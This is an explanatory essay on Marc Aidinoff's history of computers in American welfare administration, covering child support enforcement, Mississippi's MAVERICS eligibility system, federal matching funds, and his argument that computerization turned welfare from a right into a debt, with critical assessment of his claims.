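# Marc Aidinoff's history of computers and data in the American welfare state

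## Aidinoff's research and the welfare programs it studies

Marc Aidinoff is a historian of science and technology who studies how American governments moved their welfare programs onto computers. He graduated from Harvard College in 2012, worked on Barack Obama's presidential campaign, and then spent three years as a policy adviser in the Obama administration, two of them as assistant policy director for Vice President Joe Biden. MIT News' 2019 profile, *PhD student Marc Aidinoff explores how technology impacts public policy*, describes him midway through a doctorate at MIT, pursuing questions about technology and social policy that had bothered him in government. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Marc Aidinoff* page lists him as chief of staff and senior adviser at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy from 2021 to 2023. According to Harvard University's *Marc Aidinoff*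 page, he helped lead a team of 150 there, whose work included the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a nonbinding paper on automated systems. He is now an assistant professor of the history of science at Harvard.

The welfare state is the set of public programs that give money or services to people who are old, ill, unemployed or poor. Americans usually use the word "welfare" for only a small part of it, cash aid to poor families, which is Aidinoff's main subject. The rest of the system developed differently, which helps explain why the computers used in welfare deserve their own history.

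### Punch cards and caseworkers

Aidinoff divides the American welfare state into two halves, both dating to the Social Security Act of 1935. One half is the retirement pension known as Social Security. The size of a worker's pension depends on wages earned over many years, so the federal government needed a running wage record for every worker in the program. In 1937 officials learned that IBM's punch card machines could keep such records. A clerk punched each person's data into a stiff card as a pattern of holes, and machines sorted and compared the cards. One of them, the IBM 077 Collator, could merge two sorted decks, placing new cards with the old ones for the same account.

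Aidinoff retells the episode in *The History of Using Computers to Distribute Benefits Like Biden’s Relief Checks* (2021), a newspaper essay that the website Bunk republished. Frances Perkins, Franklin Roosevelt's secretary of labor, remembered years later how much the first machine had startled her, and called it "an amazing convenience". The agency that ran the pensions, the Social Security Administration, owned a general-purpose computer by the 1950s.

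The other half was Aid to Dependent Children, which gave cash to poor families, mostly single mothers and their children. This program was not run from a national file. Aidinoff writes in the conference paper *The Big Blue Welfare State* ("Big Blue" is a nickname for IBM) that human caseworkers employed by counties and states ran it into the 1970s. A caseworker took a mother's application, asked about her income and household, and decided whether she qualified.

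The two jobs call for different kinds of knowledge, which may partly explain why one was mechanized so much earlier than the other. Employers report wages regularly, but the facts that determine whether a family is poor enough for aid keep changing as people move, take in relatives, pick up side jobs, and get married. Aidinoff emphasizes this in his essay and argues that the government has always been bad at fitting aid to individual circumstances, whatever machines it had.

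The division into two halves is a simplification. The 1935 law also set up unemployment insurance, which states run, and a program for the elderly poor, which states ran as well, so aid for mothers was never the only program administered locally. The centralized half also used its machines for more than bookkeeping. McGee's *Please, Mr. Machine, give this to a human to read*, a dissertation on the Social Security Administration between 1965 and 1974, describes senior officials who tried to turn the agency's data processing toward Lyndon Johnson's goal of ending poverty. Officials with quite different aims later used the same sort of equipment to collect debts.

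### AFDC and child support enforcement

Aid to Dependent Children later became Aid to Families with Dependent Children (AFDC), which ended in 1996. The federal government and the states shared the cost. The states ran the program and set their own benefit levels, so the same family could receive much more in one state than in another.

The reasons families needed AFDC also changed. In the early years, most of the children needed help because their fathers had died. By the 1970s, most needed it because their parents had separated, divorced or never married, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Child Support Enforcement Program*, a 2016 history of the relevant laws. Congress began to look for absent fathers who might be able to pay support.

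The states at first resisted federal involvement in child support, which they regarded as a private family matter for local courts. Federal officials answered that the cost of supporting abandoned families had made it a national matter, and they won. Child support enforcement, a joint federal-state program that collects payments from parents who live apart from their children, became law in January 1975. Its chief sponsor was Russell Long, the chairman of the Senate Finance Committee, who wanted to "place the burden of caring for his [the father's] children on his own shoulders". President Gerald Ford signed the bill, but he thought parts of it pushed the federal government too far into domestic relations, and he complained of "serious privacy and administrative issues".

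The agency's staff first locate the noncustodial parent (the one who does not live with the child). They then establish paternity if nobody has done so, obtain an order that sets an amount, and collect payment. They can have an employer withhold the money from wages, intercept a tax refund, or suspend a driver's license. Each of these steps depends on finding the parent in records kept by someone else.

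Where child support money goes depends on whether the family receives cash aid. A mother on aid must sign her right to child support over to the state. Suppose she gets $300 a month in aid and the father pays $200 in support. The state keeps the $200 to repay itself and the federal government, apart from any portion it chooses to pass on to her. A mother who is not on aid can also use the program, and the agency then collects the money for her. The Congressional Research Service describes a long shift in the program's purpose from recovering welfare costs toward getting money to families. By 2014 the program served 16.3 million children and collected $28.2 billion in a year.

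Child support enforcement was also popular with nearly everybody. Both houses of Congress passed a major expansion in 1984 without a single vote against, and feminist groups and traditionalists both supported it. Ronald Reagan signed that law and another in 1988. The New Democrats, the centrists who are the main political actors in Aidinoff's history, therefore inherited the policy from a broad coalition. Bill Clinton strengthened it considerably, including with a 1998 law that penalized states for failing to build the required statewide computer system for child support. A state would lose 4 percent of its federal funds for the program in the first year, and as much as 30 percent by the fifth.

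The 1996 welfare law, which Clinton also signed, ended AFDC and with it the federal guarantee of cash aid to every family that qualified. Its replacement, Temporary Assistance for Needy Families, gave states fixed grants and much more freedom in spending them. Legal scholars quickly saw that the law also changed how welfare offices were run. *The Revolution in Welfare Administration* (Diller 2000) described a new model that relied less on rules and gave much more discretion to the staff who dealt with applicants, while central officials kept control by steering how staff used that discretion.

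### The software on the caseworker's desk

Aidinoff studies the same offices through the equipment in them. In the 2019 profile, he invites the reader to picture a meeting with a welfare caseworker who has a computer on the desk, then asks, "Does it matter who wrote that software?"

Who writes welfare software can matter even though legislatures make the rules, because those rules never specify everything the software needs. Someone has to decide which outside records to check an application against, how closely two names must match before they count as the same person, and whether a caseworker can move to the next screen when an answer is missing. These choices are policy in the ordinary sense if a legislator or senior official makes them. They may still work as policy when a contractor makes them, though no one voted on them.

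Aidinoff thinks it does matter, partly because caseworkers' routines changed to fit the tools, as *The Big Blue Welfare State* describes. Private consultants had carried many of these tools from one state to another, a movement he calls technological federalism. The relief-checks essay adds that by 1980 the government saw a citizen as a string of databases. Aidinoff borrows the historian Dan Bouk's term "data doubles" for the resulting digital stand-ins. Eligibility for food stamps or a student grant depends on the double. If the double is wrong, the person has a problem that even a sympathetic caseworker may not be able to fix.

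Before computers, a caseworker with wide discretion could be generous, but could also turn a family away out of prejudice. Aidinoff's 2022 dissertation, *A More Updated Union*, describes this earlier arrangement as "a localized system of uneven entitlements". Both ways of deciding who gets help are imperfect, and a useful comparison requires evidence about both.

Aidinoff's dissertation defines its central term, computerization, as "the social, cultural, and technological processes of designing, installing, and maintaining computer systems". For a state's welfare offices, this includes contract negotiations and years of repairs as well as the installation of the machines. The definition lets Aidinoff treat administrative software such as MAVERICS, Mississippi's automated system for checking welfare applications, as political history.

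If computerization is defined broadly enough to include the politics of ordering and installing a system, the claim that it changed politics is hard to test, because part of the effect is included in the definition of the cause. Aidinoff says that computers and the new liberal politics reinforced each other. That is plausible, but it leaves open how much of the change would have happened with paper forms and the same laws.

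### An archive of newspapers and manuals

No single archive covers the history of welfare software. Aidinoff told MIT News that his teachers had trained him to construct the archive needed to answer a question, and that in his case this had meant "a lot of newspapers and computer manuals". He worked in archives from Mississippi to Washington. At the George H. W. Bush presidential library in Texas, he found policy memos and computer manuals that helped him work out how information moved around the executive branch and what officials would have understood about the systems they were buying. He had written and read the same kind of memo as an adviser, which gave him an unusual advantage with them. He also spent a semester at the University of Mississippi and several summers teaching high school students in the Mississippi Delta.

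Aidinoff's chapter "Centrists against the Center", in Abbate and Dick's collection *Abstractions and Embodiments* (2022), opens with a 1996 story in a Massachusetts daily, the *Patriot Ledger*, about David Higgs, a father who was posting school committee minutes on his personal web page. Higgs called this "the Jeffersonian idea of democracy", and the chapter traces the word "Jeffersonian" through politicians' speeches, magazine essays and press coverage of the early internet. At the end, it returns to Higgs, whose page looks less homespun once the reader learns that almost all of its documents came from two of the committee's seven members, who wanted a more patriotic curriculum.

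Aidinoff concludes from this that historians of computing, who have become skilled at uncovering the hidden politics of machines, should also listen when people state their politics in public. The approach works well for this chapter because he wants to explain how politicians and activists talked about the internet, and they talked to reporters constantly.

Manuals and newspapers are better evidence of what officials wanted from computers than of what the computers did to the poor. A manual shows how its writers expected caseworkers to use a system, and newspapers usually report what the governor promised when it was launched. They rarely cover an applicant who gives up and goes home. Establishing how often welfare office staff worked around the system, or how many families lost aid because of an incorrect data match, requires other evidence, such as case files, error rates, and interviews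 with applicants.

### From the Macintosh to Mississippi

The project's scope has changed over time. In 2019 Aidinoff planned to begin the dissertation in 1984, the year Apple released the Macintosh, the Bell telephone monopoly was broken up, and the federal government started to measure citizens' access to computers. His main questions in 2019 were about the "digital divide", the gap between people who have computers and internet access and people who don't. He wanted to know what it meant that Clinton, Al Gore and Jesse Jackson had called closing the gap a civil rights issue. The plan already included government's own computer systems, but the dissertation was to open with consumers.

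The finished dissertation covers 1968 to 2001, and both dates come from Mississippi. The state founded an agency to centralize its computing in 1968, and in 2001 a related agency built a large facility for the technology and staff that would collect payments from citizens. The book Aidinoff has been writing since, *Rebooting Liberalism*, has a third set of dates in its subtitle, *The Computerization of the Social Contract, 1974-2004*. A version that starts in 1984 begins nine years after child support enforcement became law, while the periods covered by the dissertation and the book include both that law and the end of AFDC.

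Harvard University still lists the book as forthcoming, so for now readers have to piece together its argument from other works, of which the dissertation is the fullest statement. *The Big Blue Welfare State* follows particular systems as they moved between states, and "Centrists against the Center" covers the New Democrats and the internet. "Computerizing a Covenant", a chapter in the 2025 collection *Mastery and Drift*, discusses contract liberalism, the view that public aid is one side of a bargain. The 2021 essay applies the history to pandemic relief. Aidinoff has also co-written two books on AI: a 2025 volume for the National Academy of Sciences on its use in science, and *Auditing AI* (2026), a guide to testing AI systems, with ten co-authors.

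## How Southern politics and shared software changed welfare offices

Aidinoff focuses on Mississippi, rather than Silicon Valley as most histories of American computing do, because he thinks Southern politicians had an unusual reason to want computers. He writes in his dissertation that outsiders mocked the South as so far behind that candidates there could campaign on a promise to "never be last again". Computers helped with that promise because voters could see a new network as a sign that the state was catching up, and officials could use it to change how the government worked.

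The politicians Aidinoff describes were Democrats, many of them self-described neoliberals, who hoped to rebuild their party's support by modernizing government. He argues that computerization strengthened racial hierarchy by turning choices about how to treat whole classes of people into technical problems. For example, how much proof a poor mother must supply to get aid depends partly on how far the state is willing to trust her. Officials who treat this as a data-checking problem can discuss error rates and processing costs without discussing trust or race.

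### Mississippi's central computing agency

Mississippi's Central Data Processing Authority, founded in 1968, coordinated how other state agencies acquired and used computers. When an agency wanted new equipment, the authority issued the invitation to bid. The Mississippi Department of Archives and History's *Request for Proposal Files* (2012) list such invitations from 1970 onward.

In its first decade the authority was mostly a purchasing office. *A Performance Evaluation of the Central Data Processing Authority* (1977), by the legislature's oversight committee, PEER, found that it handled procurement as the legislature intended but had put less effort into looking for work that computers could usefully take over. The agency's age matters for Aidinoff's argument because it was more than ten years old by the time the New Democrats became a force, so they inherited the idea of centralizing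 the state's computers and gave it a new purpose.

The PEER Committee's *A Management and Operational Review of the Central Data Processing Authority* (1989) credited the authority with sparing Mississippi some of the excess capacity and cost seen in other states. But it also found that the authority was overcharging the agencies that used its computer center to pay for its own overhead.

Ten years later, the committee reviewed the nine state computer projects then under way with budgets above $1 million. One had lost its contractor and the other eight were running late or over budget, according to the PEER Committee's *Major Computer Systems in Mississippi's State Agencies* (1999). Together they were expected to cost about $19 million more than planned, an overrun of nearly a fifth. The authority's successor, the Department of Information Technology Services, had the legal power to make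 agencies manage projects properly but had not fully used it. Other states had similar problems, and the committee cited research showing that only about 16 percent of computer projects nationwide finished on time, on budget and with the promised features.

Aidinoff writes that the authority and its tools "enabled and enacted" the new liberal ideology. The reviews suggest the central agency often had less control than its legal powers implied. His history of the state ends with the payment-collection facility of 2001.

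### How a case moved through MAVERICS

MAVERICS stands for Mississippi Application Verification Eligibility Reporting and Information Control System, which is nearly a list of its tasks. Mississippi's recent rules for food stamps, now the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), and officials' descriptions of the state's old software add detail about the steps. Some details were probably different in the 1990s, when the same offices also handled AFDC.

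The process starts when a caseworker types in the family's application. This takes 45 to 60 minutes per case on the old software, according to Governing's *Can the Right Tech and Training Lower Mississippi's SNAP Error Rates?*, and the caseworker has to do it again when the family's eligibility is up for renewal.

The next step is record linkage, which means matching entries about the same person across separate databases. A 1984 federal law required states to have a system in place by September 30, 1986 that checked the income people declared against tax information (GAO 1987). (GAO, then the General Accounting Office, is Congress's auditor.) Social Security numbers connect the records. The Mississippi Administrative Code's *Automated Resources-Mandatory Use of Income Eligibility and Verification System (IEVS)* requires staff to request data on everyone in the household whose number they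 know, including people the program excludes from the benefit.

Suppose a mother reports earning $400 a month as a cleaner, and the match returns a record of $700 a month from the same employer. She may have left out some income, or the record may date from the spring, before her hours were cut. The computer can find the discrepancy, but someone has to ask her what explains it.

Once the facts are settled, the eligibility decision is mostly arithmetic. The system compares the household's income with a limit based on household size and calculates the benefit. The caseworker uses judgment earlier, when deciding what to ask and which answers to accept. The Mississippi Administrative Code's *Mandatory Verification at Initial Application* requires the worker to verify utility expenses, but a household that shares an electric bill with relatives may not have a document that proves its portion.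 So the caseworker kept some discretion, though much more of it now concerned whether a fact had been proved.

Some of the burden comes from state law. A 2017 law led Mississippi to monitor changes in income unusually closely. Bob Anderson, the state's human services director, told legislators that the state must certify a family again if its household income changes by $125 in a month, the Star Herald reported. Slow software makes each of these reviews take longer, but the number of reviews depends on rules the legislature set.

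The Mississippi Department of Human Services (2025) announced that most of its eligibility systems were more than 35 years old. MAVERICS is very likely one of them, since it does the job the department described, though the announcement did not name it. The state chose the consulting firm Deloitte to build a replacement called SUCCESS, at a five-year cost of $195.4 million (Mississippi Department of Information Technology Services, *RFP Notification of Award*, 2024). SUCCESS will replace five old systems. Anderson expected to launch it statewide in May 2027, while Governing reported February 2027.

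### Software that crossed state lines

In Aidinoff's technological federalism, welfare programs that remained legally separate began to work in similar ways as experts and systems moved around the country. This arrangement falls between a national system ordered by Washington, with the same software in every state, and about fifty unrelated systems built by states working alone.

Aidinoff's clearest example in *The Big Blue Welfare State* is a system for verifying eligibility that went from Alaska to North Dakota and then to Mississippi. A used system would appeal to a state because officials could see it working before signing a contract, and the consultants had already run into the first problems elsewhere. The consultants would still have had to change a lot, since each state set its own AFDC benefits and kept its own records. But they had little reason to redesign the parts that state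 law didn't touch, such as the order of the screens or how the program flagged a mismatch. A choice made for Alaska could therefore become part of a caseworker's routine in Mississippi without anyone there having considered it.

Aidinoff calls the consultants and technology firms "the agents of federalism", with IBM the foremost. Caseworkers in different states increasingly depended on IBM's machines and standards, which presumably made software easier to move between states.

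The Department of Health and Human Services wrote its own general plan, the Family Assistance Management Information System (FAMIS), as a standard for state AFDC systems, according to GAO's *HHS Ability to Effectively Implement Incentive Funding for State Information Systems* (1981). To get extra federal money, a state had to meet the FAMIS requirements and get federal approval for its plans. But turning a general plan into working software required much more work, and GAO's *Welfare Programs* (1992) found that federal agencies had monitored the states' projects poorly. This left contractors a lot of room to decide what the standard meant in practice.

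The systems became more alike, but the states did not pool their records. As late as 1997, states did not have to check with one another before approving an applicant, according to Route Fifty's *States' old systems can't track welfare recipients* (1997). A family could in principle collect aid in two states at once, even if the two ran closely related software. Federal officials were about to ask Congress for $20 million to start building a shared tracking system.

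The same article gives a reason not to generalize too far from Alaska, North Dakota and Mississippi, which all have small populations. Only 26 percent of state systems dated from the 1970s, but they handled 53 percent of the country's cases, about three times as many per system as newer ones. Most families on welfare may therefore have been in states still using older systems.

Shared contractors remain important. When it announced the contract, the Mississippi Department of Human Services said that Deloitte had built dozens of eligibility systems over four decades, and that those it still maintains serve more than 40 million people.

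### What a 90 percent match did to the price

Aidinoff thinks the main business strategy behind all this was to pursue federal matching money, which covers a fixed percentage of a state's spending. Before the 1980s, Washington paid 50 percent of the cost of developing an AFDC computer system. A 1980 law raised this to 90 percent for systems that met federal requirements, and the rate fell back to 50 percent for most states in April 1994, according to GAO's *Automated Welfare Systems* (1994).

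A $10 million system cost the state $5 million at a 50 percent match and $1 million at a 90 percent match. A legislature that would never have spent $5 million on computers for welfare offices might well spend $1 million, and it had less reason to worry if the contractor's price went up.

Rates also differed between programs, so a system that served several of them had to divide its costs. GAO found that food stamps typically carried 30 to 35 percent of the development cost of a shared system, and Medicaid, the health program for poor people, about 20 percent. Here is how the bill for a $10 million system might have looked in the mid-1980s:

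| Program | Assigned cost | Federal share | State pays |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AFDC | $5 million | 90% | $500,000 |
| Food stamps | $3 million | 75% | $750,000 |
| Medicaid | $2 million | 90% | $200,000 |
| Total | $10 million | 85.5% | $1.45 million |

Moving $1 million of the cost from food stamps to AFDC would have saved the state another $150,000 without changing the software. A consultant who knew these rules could offer a poor state savings as well as code.

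The high match covered only part of what states spent. From 1984 to 1992 the federal government put $6.8 billion into state welfare systems, in 1993 dollars, and only $1.2 billion of that came at the higher rates. The rest went toward running the systems, which the federal government matched at 50 percent. Once a state had bought a system cheaply, it was committed to years of operating costs at this much lower rate.

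### The Jeffersonian internet

During the same period, national Democrats were promoting a very different kind of network. In "Centrists against the Center", his chapter in Abbate and Dick's collection, Aidinoff explains how they made it politically attractive. Engineers had favored decentralized networks for decades, but their arguments were of little use in an election. Paul Baran's 1964 report for the RAND Corporation recommended such networks to the Air Force because messages could still get through after an enemy destroyed some of the stations. Later, personal computer makers presented decentralization as a way for individuals to resist the state. Neither argument suited politicians who wanted the government to help build a civilian network.

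Al Gore, then a senator from Tennessee, wanted federal "seed capital" to attract private investors. In a 1991 essay for *Scientific American*, he compared capitalism and representative democracy to a computer that divides its work among many small processors instead of sending everything through one central unit. He also described Thomas Jefferson, a little awkwardly, as a man empowered by the printing press.

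Mitchell Kapor took up the theme after Clinton and Gore won the White House. He was a founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online. In 1993 he described the Jeffersonian view as "very decentralized, very non-hierarchical". He used it to promote a compromise in which private companies would own the cables, while the government funded research, encouraged common standards and protected privacy and free speech. The government had turned the main network over to private operators by 1995.

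Aidinoff argues that the word also carried a racial message. Jefferson's ideal of independent farmers, each governing his own land, depended on slavery, and segregationists later cited him in their fight against federal power. Meanwhile, the New Democrats were trying to win white voters by loosening the party's association with Black civil rights.

The chapter explains convincingly why politicians found the word useful, but it is less convincing about whether the word shaped the network. Gore and Kapor both invoked Jefferson, though they wanted different amounts of government involvement. By 1996 Newt Gingrich, the Republican Speaker of the House, was invoking him too, and he wanted less government than either. Since the word could support all three positions, it probably did not decide which of them won.

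The Jeffersonian internet differed sharply from welfare computers, though Aidinoff does not compare them in the chapter. An internet user in 1995 could choose what to post and what to keep private, while a mother applying for AFDC had to hand over her Social Security number so that officials could search for her in other agencies' files. Welfare was also decentralized, since each state ran its own program, but for her this meant only that her file was kept in Jackson rather than Washington.

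The financing was more similar, since Gore's seed capital and the 90 percent match both used federal money to get private companies to build systems the federal government would not run.

### California's earlier fraud checks

California tried computers on welfare applicants before the South did. Yvonne Bramble's *I am a statistic*, a 2022 article in the media journal *Jump Cut*, describes the state's Earnings Clearance System, a computerized check for welfare fraud that grew out of a 1971 state law. Ronald Reagan was governor, and Democrats in the legislature supported the effort. Bramble sees the system as a counterattack on the welfare rights movement, in which poor women, most of them Black, had organized to claim benefits that local offices had denied them. Caseloads in three Bay Area counties had more than doubled during the 1960s.

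Reagan's officials had planned something much larger, a computer network that would connect the state government to all 58 county welfare offices, and gave companies thirty days to submit detailed proposals. Several counties and the state's own finance department objected, and the project was over by January 1973. Twenty years later, 52 of the 54 states and territories in GAO's survey, including Mississippi, had a statewide AFDC system, but California still did not.

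Bramble and Aidinoff largely describe different stages. California ran an early check aimed at fraud, and Mississippi later installed a system that handled the whole application. Bramble and Aidinoff also agree on a good deal, including that officials presented political decisions about poor people as technical ones.

Bramble and Aidinoff disagree about how the methods spread. Bramble writes that other states copied California's techniques, which then became national policy during Reagan's presidency, while Aidinoff's example starts in Alaska. They could both be right if the idea of checking applicants' earnings by computer came from California and the software came from elsewhere. Bramble's account would be considerably stronger if the people who drafted the 1984 federal matching requirement relied on California's experience.

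California's failure also suggests a less political explanation for Mississippi's success. A statewide system is easier to install in a small state than in one with 58 counties, some of which are already satisfied with their own computers. By June 1993, nearly every state had some kind of system, whether or not its politicians had promised that the state would never be last again. Federal money and requirements explain this spread better than Southern politics does. Aidinoff's Southern focus is more useful for explaining why Democrats in a poor state were proud of these systems and what they hoped voters would see in them.

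## The argument that computers turned welfare from a right into a debt

The Democrats who were proud of their welfare computers also hoped that the machines would calm the politics of welfare. Aidinoff, in "Computerizing a Covenant", his chapter in *Mastery and Drift*, builds his most ambitious argument on that hope. It has four steps:

1. In the 1980s, liberals believed that automating welfare would make it less potent as a racially charged election issue.
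2. The linked systems they built let states track aid to a poor family as a debt that the noncustodial parent owed.
3. The Family Support Act of 1988 endorsed this approach and put more money into computers. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan of New York led the effort, and Bill Clinton, then governor of Arkansas, supported it.
4. The resulting system was good at collecting money but politically weak, which left the entitlement to aid open to abolition in 1996.

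Aidinoff concludes that liberals changed the "underlying logic" of welfare from rights to contract. A rights-based program pays a family because it qualifies. Under contract liberalism, the payment also creates an obligation. The contract is unusual because the mother receives the aid, while the father, who may never have agreed to anything, owes the debt.

### The earlier right to welfare

Aidinoff's argument depends on an older idea of welfare as a right, and he has good grounds for saying that one existed. In *Welfare and Rights Before the Movement*, the legal historian Karen Tani finds that public assistance officials used the language of rights in the years after the Social Security Act of 1935, long before the welfare rights movement.

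Tani treats local administration as an enduring problem, and a right to welfare did little for a mother where a prejudiced caseworker could turn her away.

The dates also pose a problem for Aidinoff's argument. AFDC remained a legal entitlement throughout the 1980s, and the law professor Christine Cimini, in *The New Contract* (2002), associates the move to a contractual model with the welfare reform that ended AFDC. Some of the obligations also predated the work of the liberals he describes. Since 1975, a mother on AFDC had been required to sign over her child support, help the state identify the father, and supply her Social Security number. So for about twenty years, families had a right to aid and also generated a debt by using it.

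Cimini also argues that contract law can protect welfare recipients against unfair treatment. If so, a contract doesn't have to leave them worse off than a right would, though much depends on who writes the terms.

### Taking the politics out of welfare

Republicans had attacked AFDC for years, most famously in Ronald Reagan's stories about "welfare queens". In *Thinking like a Technocrat*, a review of *Mastery and Drift* for the Cleveland Review of Books, Henry Tonks explains that computers were supposed to let liberals present AFDC as a matter of competent management instead of having to win a difficult argument about who deserved aid. Aidinoff writes in the chapter that there are few things liberal politicians "claim to hate as much as politics". Tonks names Ray Mabus of Mississippi, Michael Dukakis of Massachusetts and Clinton as governors who took up this approach to welfare.

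But Tonks also notes that Tommy Thompson, the Republican governor of Wisconsin, pioneered welfare computerization. Thompson had no obvious reason to shield AFDC from Republican attacks. Liberals may well have had the motive Aidinoff gives them, but politicians could also want computers for other reasons, such as saving money or catching parents who didn't pay.

Child support was also much easier to defend than AFDC. Bryce Christensen, writing about the politics of "deadbeat dads", quotes a California attorney who called child support "the best rhetoric in the world". A politician who talked about computers that found missing fathers could sound both tough and generous on welfare.

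This shifted the focus from mothers to fathers but did not necessarily remove race. *Nonmarital Fathers in Family Court* (2022), a law review article, describes hearings at which states summon fathers, often poor, Black and unmarried, to explain why they haven't paid. The courts hold them to a middle-class standard of fatherhood that many cannot afford to meet. These hearings fit Aidinoff's view that racial hierarchy survived the attempt to make welfare technical.

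### One family's account in 1996

This example of the debt uses rules and amounts from *Child Support Enforcement Program*, a chapter of the 1996 Green Book, Congress's reference guide to social programs. A mother receives $300 a month from AFDC. The agency has found the father, obtained a child support order for $200 a month, and collects all of it.

| Monthly item | Amount |
|---|---:|
| AFDC grant to the mother | $300 |
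| Child support the father pays | $200 |
| Part passed on to the mother | $50 |
| Part the government keeps | $150 |
| Mother's total income from both | $350 |
| Increase in the father's debt to the state | $100 |

The father's payments reduce what he owes for the grant, but the grant is larger, so his debt keeps growing. After two years the mother has received $7,200 in AFDC, the father has paid $4,800, and he owes $2,400 even though he never missed a payment. The $200 he pays each month makes his children $50 a month better off.

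The state and federal governments would divide the $150 according to their shares of AFDC costs. Mississippi would keep $30 and send $120 to the federal government, which paid about 80 percent of the state's AFDC costs. California would keep $75.

Once the mother leaves welfare, the $200 a month goes to her. If the father pays $250, the state can keep the extra $50 until he has cleared the old debt, which would take four years. It can also let the family have the extra money.

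Most cases went less smoothly. The Green Book estimates that only about 20 percent of AFDC families received the $50 in 1995, and 15 percent in Mississippi. Collections that year equaled 13.6 percent of AFDC payments nationwide. The 1980s computers made it possible to track a great deal of debt, but taxpayers still paid most of the cost of AFDC.

### The laws behind the debt

Welfare payments could become a debt by law, without computers. Many states had laws that made AFDC payments a debt of the absent parent if no support order existed. Other states relied on an old common-law principle that a father must reimburse anyone who feeds, clothes or houses his child. Congress also made support debts assigned to the state very hard to escape through bankruptcy.

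A 1986 law did even more to make the debt permanent. It turned each missed payment into a court judgment on the day it was due and sharply limited judges' power to reduce the amount afterward. Before the law, if a father ignored a $200 monthly order for 36 months and owed $7,200, a judge in some states could lower the order to $100 and apply the change to the past, cutting the debt to $3,600. Congress wanted to protect mothers and children from losing money they were owed, but the law also meant that if a man lost his job and didn't go to court promptly, no judge could forgive the debt that built up in the meantime.

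Courts had long been pursuing fathers for support. Katz (2019), in a dissertation on family courts, finds that much of how these courts now operate came from making nonsupport a crime. One chapter, about men who challenged support orders, is titled "Duty, not debt", so the legal nature of the obligation was in dispute well before anyone automated its enforcement.

Aidinoff's claim that policy choices about classes of people became technical problems is stronger when applied to the size of child support orders. Judges used to set the amount case by case. Congress told states to write numerical guidelines in 1984, and in 1988 it required that the resulting amount be presumed correct. Under Wisconsin's formula, a father of two owed 25 percent of his gross income, so one who earned $800 a month would owe $200, with nothing set aside for his own food and rent. Delaware's formula first let each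 parent keep enough to live on. Whether a poor man should be allowed to keep a minimum income is a moral question, and both states built their answer into a formula that an official could apply without discussing that question.

In the chapter *Rendering gendered social problems technical* (2022), Kay Cook makes the related argument that governments recast the social problems behind child support as technical and personal ones. In the American case, though, the formula did the recasting, and a clerk could have applied it without a computer. Aidinoff's claim can also obscure a benefit of formulas, since awards were low and varied greatly between similar families when judges had a free hand.

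The Federal Parent Locator Service, which helps states find absent parents, used computers to compare lists of names and Social Security numbers with other agencies' files every week or two. The service could give a state a father's address and employer, and the state could then order the employer to deduct child support from his wages. Doing this by hand would have been close to impossible for millions of parents, many of whom changed jobs or moved between states.

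Aidinoff argues that computers and liberal policy reinforced each other, and the Green Book partly supports this. It reports that Congress paid 90 percent of the cost of state systems because it considered large databases the key to cost-effective enforcement. Confidence in computers therefore influenced policy before most of the systems worked.

South Carolina had no automated statewide system until 2019, yet it was no more lenient, which suggests that computers weren't necessary for treating support as a debt and punishing people who didn't pay it. The Supreme Court case *Turner v. Rogers* (2011) concerned a father whom a South Carolina family court had jailed for nonpayment after a hearing that lasted only minutes. But the state had no reliable way of noticing who had stopped paying. According to the Associated Press (2017), its 47 separate networks let parents skip payments for months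 undetected, or disappear from the system by moving to another county.

This suggests a narrower version of Aidinoff's claim, in which legislatures and courts created the debt and computers let states collect it from many more people. Comparing similar states that automated early and late would help establish how much computers contributed.

### The Family Support Act and the fifty states

Moynihan's Family Support Act was a compromise between the parties. Democrats accepted work requirements, and Republicans accepted federal money for job training and for child care and health coverage while parents moved into work. The law offered the poor help in return for effort, which is a fair example of contract liberalism.

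For fathers, the main change was automatic wage withholding. Under the 1984 rules, employers started deducting support only after a parent fell behind. Beginning in November 1990, the 1988 law required deductions from the start for new or modified orders in the government program, unless the parents agreed otherwise or a court found good reason for an exception. The same requirement applied to nearly all new support orders from 1994.

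The law also required every state to have an approved, statewide computer system running by October 1995. Congress had already authorized the 90 percent federal subsidy for child support systems in 1980 and extended it to hardware in 1984. In 1986, federal officials decided that states seeking this subsidy must normally adopt a system from another state, so in child support the federal government promoted what Aidinoff calls technological federalism.

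Aidinoff writes that the national welfare state proved "able to automate debt collection across all fifty states". That automation came far later than the chapter's 1980s setting implies. Federal officials had approved only five state systems by May 1996. In *Central child support collection systems elusive*, Merry Mayer reported in early 2000 that nine states and the District of Columbia still lacked certification. California had dropped Lockheed Martin as its contractor after the estimated cost rose from $99 million to $345 million.

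South Carolina was the last state to have its automated child support system certified. The South Carolina Department of Social Services (2019) announced federal certification in September 2019. By then the state had run up $170 million in fines, according to Nextgov's *After 30 Years, the Last State Finally Automated Its Child Support System* (2019). So the claim about fifty states is true today if it means approved statewide systems, but it was false in 2004, the last year Aidinoff's forthcoming book covers.

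A looser reading is easier to defend, because every state had to use the federal program that intercepted tax refunds, which it did in more than a million cases in 1995. This was automated debt collection on a national scale, even if the state's other records were disorganized.

Centralization could also make collection worse, at least for a while. When Illinois moved all its child support payments to a single county office, Mayer reports, the new software failed in its first month, and the backlog at one point reached about 8,900 checks. The governor asked more than 300 utility companies to waive late fees for families whose support had not arrived. The head of North Carolina's program complained that the old county system had processed payments in 24 hours and that mailing them to a central office added three to five days.

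### What enforcement did for children

Aidinoff's dissertation calls the computerized welfare state "a national regime of extraction". The phrase fits the father in the illustration, but it poorly describes where most of the money went. The program collected $10.8 billion in 1995, and about three quarters of it went to families not on AFDC.

The government as a whole didn't make a profit either. States gained $431 million from the program that year, while the federal government lost nearly $1.3 billion. Mississippi, the focus of Aidinoff's history, was among the minority of states that lost money on it in 1994. The public was subsidizing a collection service for parents, many of whom weren't poor.

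Those parents had a strong claim to the service. A child needs food and housing whether or not the parents live together, and weak enforcement leaves the mother to pay for nearly everything. The Congressional Research Service reports that child support makes up 57 percent of income for poor custodial families that receive all they are owed. Enforcement was also weaker for Black mothers. In 1991, about 36 percent of Black mothers eligible for support had an award, compared with 64 percent of white mothers. An account of racial harm limited to the fathers whom states pursued would leave out these women.

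It is harder to say how much automation raised collections. The Congressional Research Service says that people commonly credit better technology with making the program more effective. Collections through wage withholding grew from $2.1 billion in 1989 to $6.1 billion in 1995, which fits this view. But the law on withholding changed at the same time, and total collections nearly doubled after inflation between 1988 and 1995, when hardly any states had an approved system. Many had partial or unapproved systems that may have helped.

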